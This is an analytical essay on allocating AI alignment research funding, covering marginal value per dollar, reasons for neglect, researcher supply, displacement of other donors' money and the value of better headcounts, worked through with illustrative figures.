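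An agenda may also have few researchers for reasons that should discourage a funder. Researchers may have tried it and found that it doesn't work, or nobody may know what to do first. The work may have to wait for a result from another agenda, or three people may be enough to finish it.

Newness is harder to classify as a reason for neglect. Emergent misalignment was a small research area in 2025 because it had only just begun, which is unrelated to its value. But this kind of neglect tends to end without a funder's help, because other researchers read the papers too. Funding the area early is therefore useful, but less so the sooner others start working on it.

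People usually invent a flattering explanation for the neglect of an agenda they already like. They can check it in an afternoon by asking two or three researchers who considered the agenda why they chose something else.

### From people to dollars

Funders need the marginal value per dollar, which is the marginal value per FTE divided by the cost of adding an FTE. Suppose, using invented figures, that a theorist costs $300,000 a year and an interpretability researcher costs $600,000, half of it for compute. The theory agenda's lead over interpretability then doubles, from 45-fold per FTE to 90-fold per dollar.

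Klavans and Boyack found that prominent topics receive far more funding per researcher than obscure ones. If alignment is similar, headcounts understate how much more money goes to the large agendas. However, average funding per researcher is only a guide to the cost of adding one, because the next researcher may cost much more than the last.

Computing credits are sometimes a better purchase than more staff time. If $50,000 of credits makes a $300,000 researcher 25 per cent more productive, the grant has bought the equivalent of a quarter of an FTE, compared with a sixth if the money had gone on salary. Salary is the better purchase if the credits raise productivity by less than about 17 per cent.

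### Finding the researchers

Junior researchers seem plentiful, since many graduate from fellowships each year and many of those fellowships accept under 3 per cent of applicants. Senior people who can mentor the graduates are scarce, so organisations are reluctant to hire anyone who can't work independently. A grant therefore achieves more in an agenda that already has experienced researchers with time to supervise, which is a point in favour of the larger agendas.

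The supply of candidates also differs by subject. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg sorted the projects of four fellowships by research theme to see where the field is training its next researchers. A funder could use such a list to estimate how many candidates each agenda will have next year.

A shortage of candidates matters most for large grants to small agendas. If a grant to heuristic explanations would pay for ten people but only two suitable candidates can be found, the agenda grows from 3.2 to 5.2 FTEs instead of 13.2. On the earlier assumptions, two hires would solve another 7 percentage points of its problem, while ten would solve another 21. Seven points is still more than the one point that ten people would add to reverse engineering. The funder can also spend the other eight salaries elsewhere, which is better than hiring eight unsuitable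 people to use up the grant.

If nobody suitable is looking for a job, the funder has to attract people from other topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how biomedical scientists respond when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets money aside for a chosen topic. Getting a scientist to work on even slightly different topics took substantial funding. According to the abstract of a 2018 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published paper's abstract omits this estimate, so the funder should treat it as a rough indication.

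Money also mattered much less than familiarity with the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to the topic raised a scientist's chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

If moving a specialist into heuristic explanations cost $1 million a year on top of a $300,000 salary, each hire would cost 4.3 times as much as one who needed no persuading, and the agenda's lead over reverse engineering would fall from 45 times to about 10. The same extra cost would reduce emergent misalignment's lead from 6.3 times to 1.5, but the actual extra cost would probably be much smaller for that agenda because its experiments use skills that many alignment researchers already have. Alignment researchers are also younger than most NIH grantees, rarely have a laboratory to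 re-equip and often work on several agendas at once, so the NIH figure is more likely to be too high for alignment than too low.

Paying researchers to change topics can be worth the cost. Myers also estimated the grants' productivity and found that the scientists who pursued targeted funding may have been productive enough to more than make up for the extra expense.

Some applicants will change the title of their project and little else. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared the European Union's research programmes with NIH funding, using project descriptions and the papers that followed. The programmes clearly changed which projects received money, but had a more moderate effect on what the researchers published. A funder can guard against relabelled projects by asking applicants which papers or tools they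 expect to produce, and whether they would produce them without the grant.

### Money that would have come anyway

Displacement is the part of a grant that only replaces money or people the agenda would have had anyway. Let *v* be the value of a dollar spent on the agenda, *d* the displaced share of the grant and *v*′ the value of a dollar where the displaced money goes instead. The grant's true value per dollar is

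$$(1-d)\,v + d\,v'$$

Suppose a grant would do 10 units of good, but another donor would otherwise have provided 60 per cent of the money. That donor now spends it on other work, which would do 4 units of good if it received the full amount of the grant. The new money does 0.4 × 10 = 4 units of good and the other donor's money does 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, for a total of 6.4. If the other donor had spent the money on something worthless outside the field, the total would be 4.

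Displacement can reverse a ranking. An agenda worth 7 per unit with only 10 per cent displacement yields 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7, so it beats the one worth 10. But displacement loses no value if the other donor's next choice is equally good. A critic who thinks funders have already evened out marginal values therefore can't also object much to displacement among those funders.

People can be displaced too. Estimated from headcount alone, one more researcher adds 6.3 to emergent misalignment and 4.5 to chain-of-thought monitoring, in units of what one more person adds to reverse engineering. Moving someone from monitoring to emergent misalignment therefore gains only 1.8, whereas bringing in someone new to the field gains the full 6.3. If the monitoring team quickly replaces the person who left with an equally able newcomer to the field, most of the 4.5 loss disappears.

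A low headcount is some evidence of low displacement, because fewer people could do the same work or pay for it. The evidence is weak for a new agenda in a fast-growing field. It is weaker still at the end of 2026, because a lot of new money may be on the way. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's November IPO price. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

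*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list. Most of that will surely go to other causes, but one per cent of it would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. If new donors would have paid for a project from mid-2027, a grant in December 2026 gives it a six-month head start, and the funder should value that head start instead of the whole project.

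Those donations depend on share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80 per cent of their value within two years, and how exposed safety funders would be. One commenter reported an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude and said their own guess would have been higher if anything. Suppose displacement is 80 per cent if the boom continues and 20 per cent if it ends. With a 10 per cent chance of a crash, expected displacement is 74 per cent, and the grant in the example is worth 5.6 instead of 6.4. With a 30 per cent chance, it is worth 6.3. According to another comment, funding may matter less if AI has stalled. If that is right, the crash scenario should get less weight.

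Two donors who both like a project may also each wait for the other to pay. Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants, is meant to prevent this. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, shows who has funded an agenda before. Neither shows what would have happened without a grant. A funder's best evidence on that may be what happened to the projects it refused. If 12 of the last 20 alignment projects it refused went ahead on a similar scale, 60 per cent is a sensible first guess for *d*.

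### How alignment funders choose

Published calls for proposals give little sign that funders use effort counts. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, but gave no headcount for any of them. It said that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and wasn't meant to identify the most important directions. It marked eight favourite areas with a star and three others with a dagger, meaning a high bar, and asked applicants considering several areas to avoid those three.

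Crowding did influence the call, but it wasn't quantified. The call asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders in research on finding the concepts a network represents, because they were the most widely studied approach. But neglect alone earned no special treatment. Entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence had a dagger, even though the call said there was an important possibility that no current approach would be enough. Estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, which is close to the aims of heuristic explanations, had a star.

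That selection is a reason to doubt that funders have already evened out marginal values. An area that no evaluator knows well could be underfunded for years without anyone having judged it poor. Selecting this way is still sensible for a small team, since evaluators make fewer mistakes in fields they understand.

The grantmaker does consider neglectedness in its internal work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a fellowship advertisement, lists write-ups of importance, neglectedness and tractability among the tasks of junior grantmakers. Fellows also interview outside experts and pitch neglected work to potential grantees. The team granted more than $150 million in 2025, so even a rough note could affect a lot of money. Coefficient Giving has since launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to take on critical problems "that no one owns". For such a problem, the effort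 count is zero and the formula fails, so recruiting someone to start work on it is more useful than calculating a score.

In other calls, funders set a theme and applicants compete within it. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* invites research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI, with grants in two tiers: up to $1 million, and from $1 million to over $5 million. Under such a broad call, the number and quality of applications partly determine how much each agenda receives.

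AE Studio, a software consultancy that pays for alignment research from its profits, has made the most explicit use of neglect. Its "neglected approaches" programme began from the view that researchers had explored only a small fraction of plausible ideas. The company supported this with a simple model in which 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being crucial. The chance that at least one is crucial is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent.

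That arithmetic is correct, but it requires a budget large enough to fund all 100 approaches. Funding only ten gives a less than 10 per cent chance that at least one is crucial. The result also depends on the approaches being independent. If there is an even chance that all 100 are hopeless, and otherwise each has a 2 per cent chance of being crucial, the average for a single approach is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one is crucial falls to 43 per cent. The model also doesn't compare funding a neglected approach with adding one more person to a popular one.

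In practice, AE Studio used neglect to filter ideas and other criteria to choose among them. It asked the alignment community for ideas that were both neglected and plausible, and published ten of its own. It also considered searching a large collection of alignment writing for underrepresented topics. One of its proposals was to reverse-engineer how the brain produces prosocial behaviour. It attributed the neglect of this idea to the field's background in mathematics and computer science, which may have limited its exposure to cognitive science. AE Studio had neuroscientists on its staff, so this missing-skills explanation gave it a better reason than most to pursue the idea.

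### Other ways to compare agendas

A funder can estimate a project's effects directly, without a curve or a headcount. Suppose a monitoring project has a 30 per cent chance of working, developers have a 40 per cent chance of adopting the result, and adoption would prevent 0.5 per cent of a harm worth 1,000 units. The project is worth 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 0.6 units, before any allowance for displacement. This method needs a concrete plan and someone who can judge each step. It works badly for exploratory research, which may prove useful in ways nobody listed, and an optimist can inflate every factor a little. The estimate is also not very precise. If each of the four factors has a 90 per cent range from a third to three times its estimate, and the errors are independent, the product has an 81-fold range, nearly as wide as the hundredfold range for importance times tractability.

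Another method is to ask researchers what doubling their agenda would achieve, then divide the answer by the number of people it would take. This allows for increasing returns if the researchers expect them. But the people who know an agenda best usually want it to grow, and they tend to imagine excellent recruits. Doubling is also harder to picture for a large agenda. The three researchers on heuristic explanations can say what three more would do, but nobody on reverse engineering can picture the work of another 141. For a large agenda, it is better to ask what the next five people would do. The researchers should name the projects in both cases, so that an outsider can judge them.

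A funder with a record of past applications can compare the weakest proposals it funded with the best ones it refused. If the best refused proposal on heuristic explanations looks better than the weakest funded proposal on reverse engineering, moving money from reverse engineering to heuristic explanations would have done more good. This comparison comes closest to measuring marginal value. It also tests whether marginal values are already equal across agendas. If they are, the weakest funded grants in every agenda should look about equally good.

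The method fails where nobody applies. An agenda of three people may produce no refused proposals, but that isn't evidence of what new recruits could do. Evaluators may also score unfamiliar work low in both groups. Any single proposal near the line may be there by mistake, so the funder should compare about five on each side and hide the original decisions from whoever rescores them.

The approach in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* suggests a cheaper test. A funder could ask each team how much of its budget it would give up for another researcher or for more compute. The teams that offer the most expect to make the best use of the added researcher or compute. But the offers reflect what each team thinks its results are worth, so a team that overrates its agenda will bid too much.

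These methods rest on different judgements, so if a direct estimate, the researchers' own projects and the rejected proposals all favour the agenda with fewer people, the funder has a much better reason to fund it than its low headcount.

### Is a better count worth paying for?

A better count has value only if it might change the decision. Its expected value is the chance that it changes the decision multiplied by the average gain when it does. The table applies this to a $1 million grant, treating the ranges from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* as 90 per cent intervals. It assumes logarithmic returns and a perfect count. The gain is relative to the expected value of the grant the funder would have made without the better count.

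| Choice | Chance the count changes it | Average gain if it does | Value of a perfect count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment or chain-of-thought monitoring, otherwise equal | 34% | 61% | $210,000 |
| The same, if emergent misalignment scores three times higher on importance times tractability | 5% | 24% | $11,000 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring or reverse engineering, otherwise equal | 2% | 5% | $900 |

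In the first case, the funder initially prefers emergent misalignment, and perfect counts are worth as much as a 21 per cent larger grant. If counting both agendas properly took a week and cost $5,000, the funder should do it. For a grant of $20,000, the same count would be worth only about $4,200, less than its cost.

In the second case, the funder already has a strong reason to prefer one agenda, and a count will rarely change that preference. A perfect count would still be worth $11,000, but a real one would have some error and be worth less. In the third case, the headcounts are so far apart that refining them is a waste of time.

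Spending the week on importance and tractability might be better. If both are uncertain over a hundredfold range, learning their true product for the first pair of agendas would be worth about 51 per cent of the grant, compared with 21 per cent for the headcounts. No one can learn the true product in a week, but a week of interviews that provided half that value would be worth more than a perfect count.

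A grantmaker's time is also worth more than their salary, because so few people make these grants that a week spent counting researchers leaves some good proposal unread. A count is more worthwhile if several funders use it, so publishing it can justify work that no single grant would. A funder who thinks headcounts partly reflect other people's knowledge should value a better count less, because each correction then changes the estimated marginal value by less.
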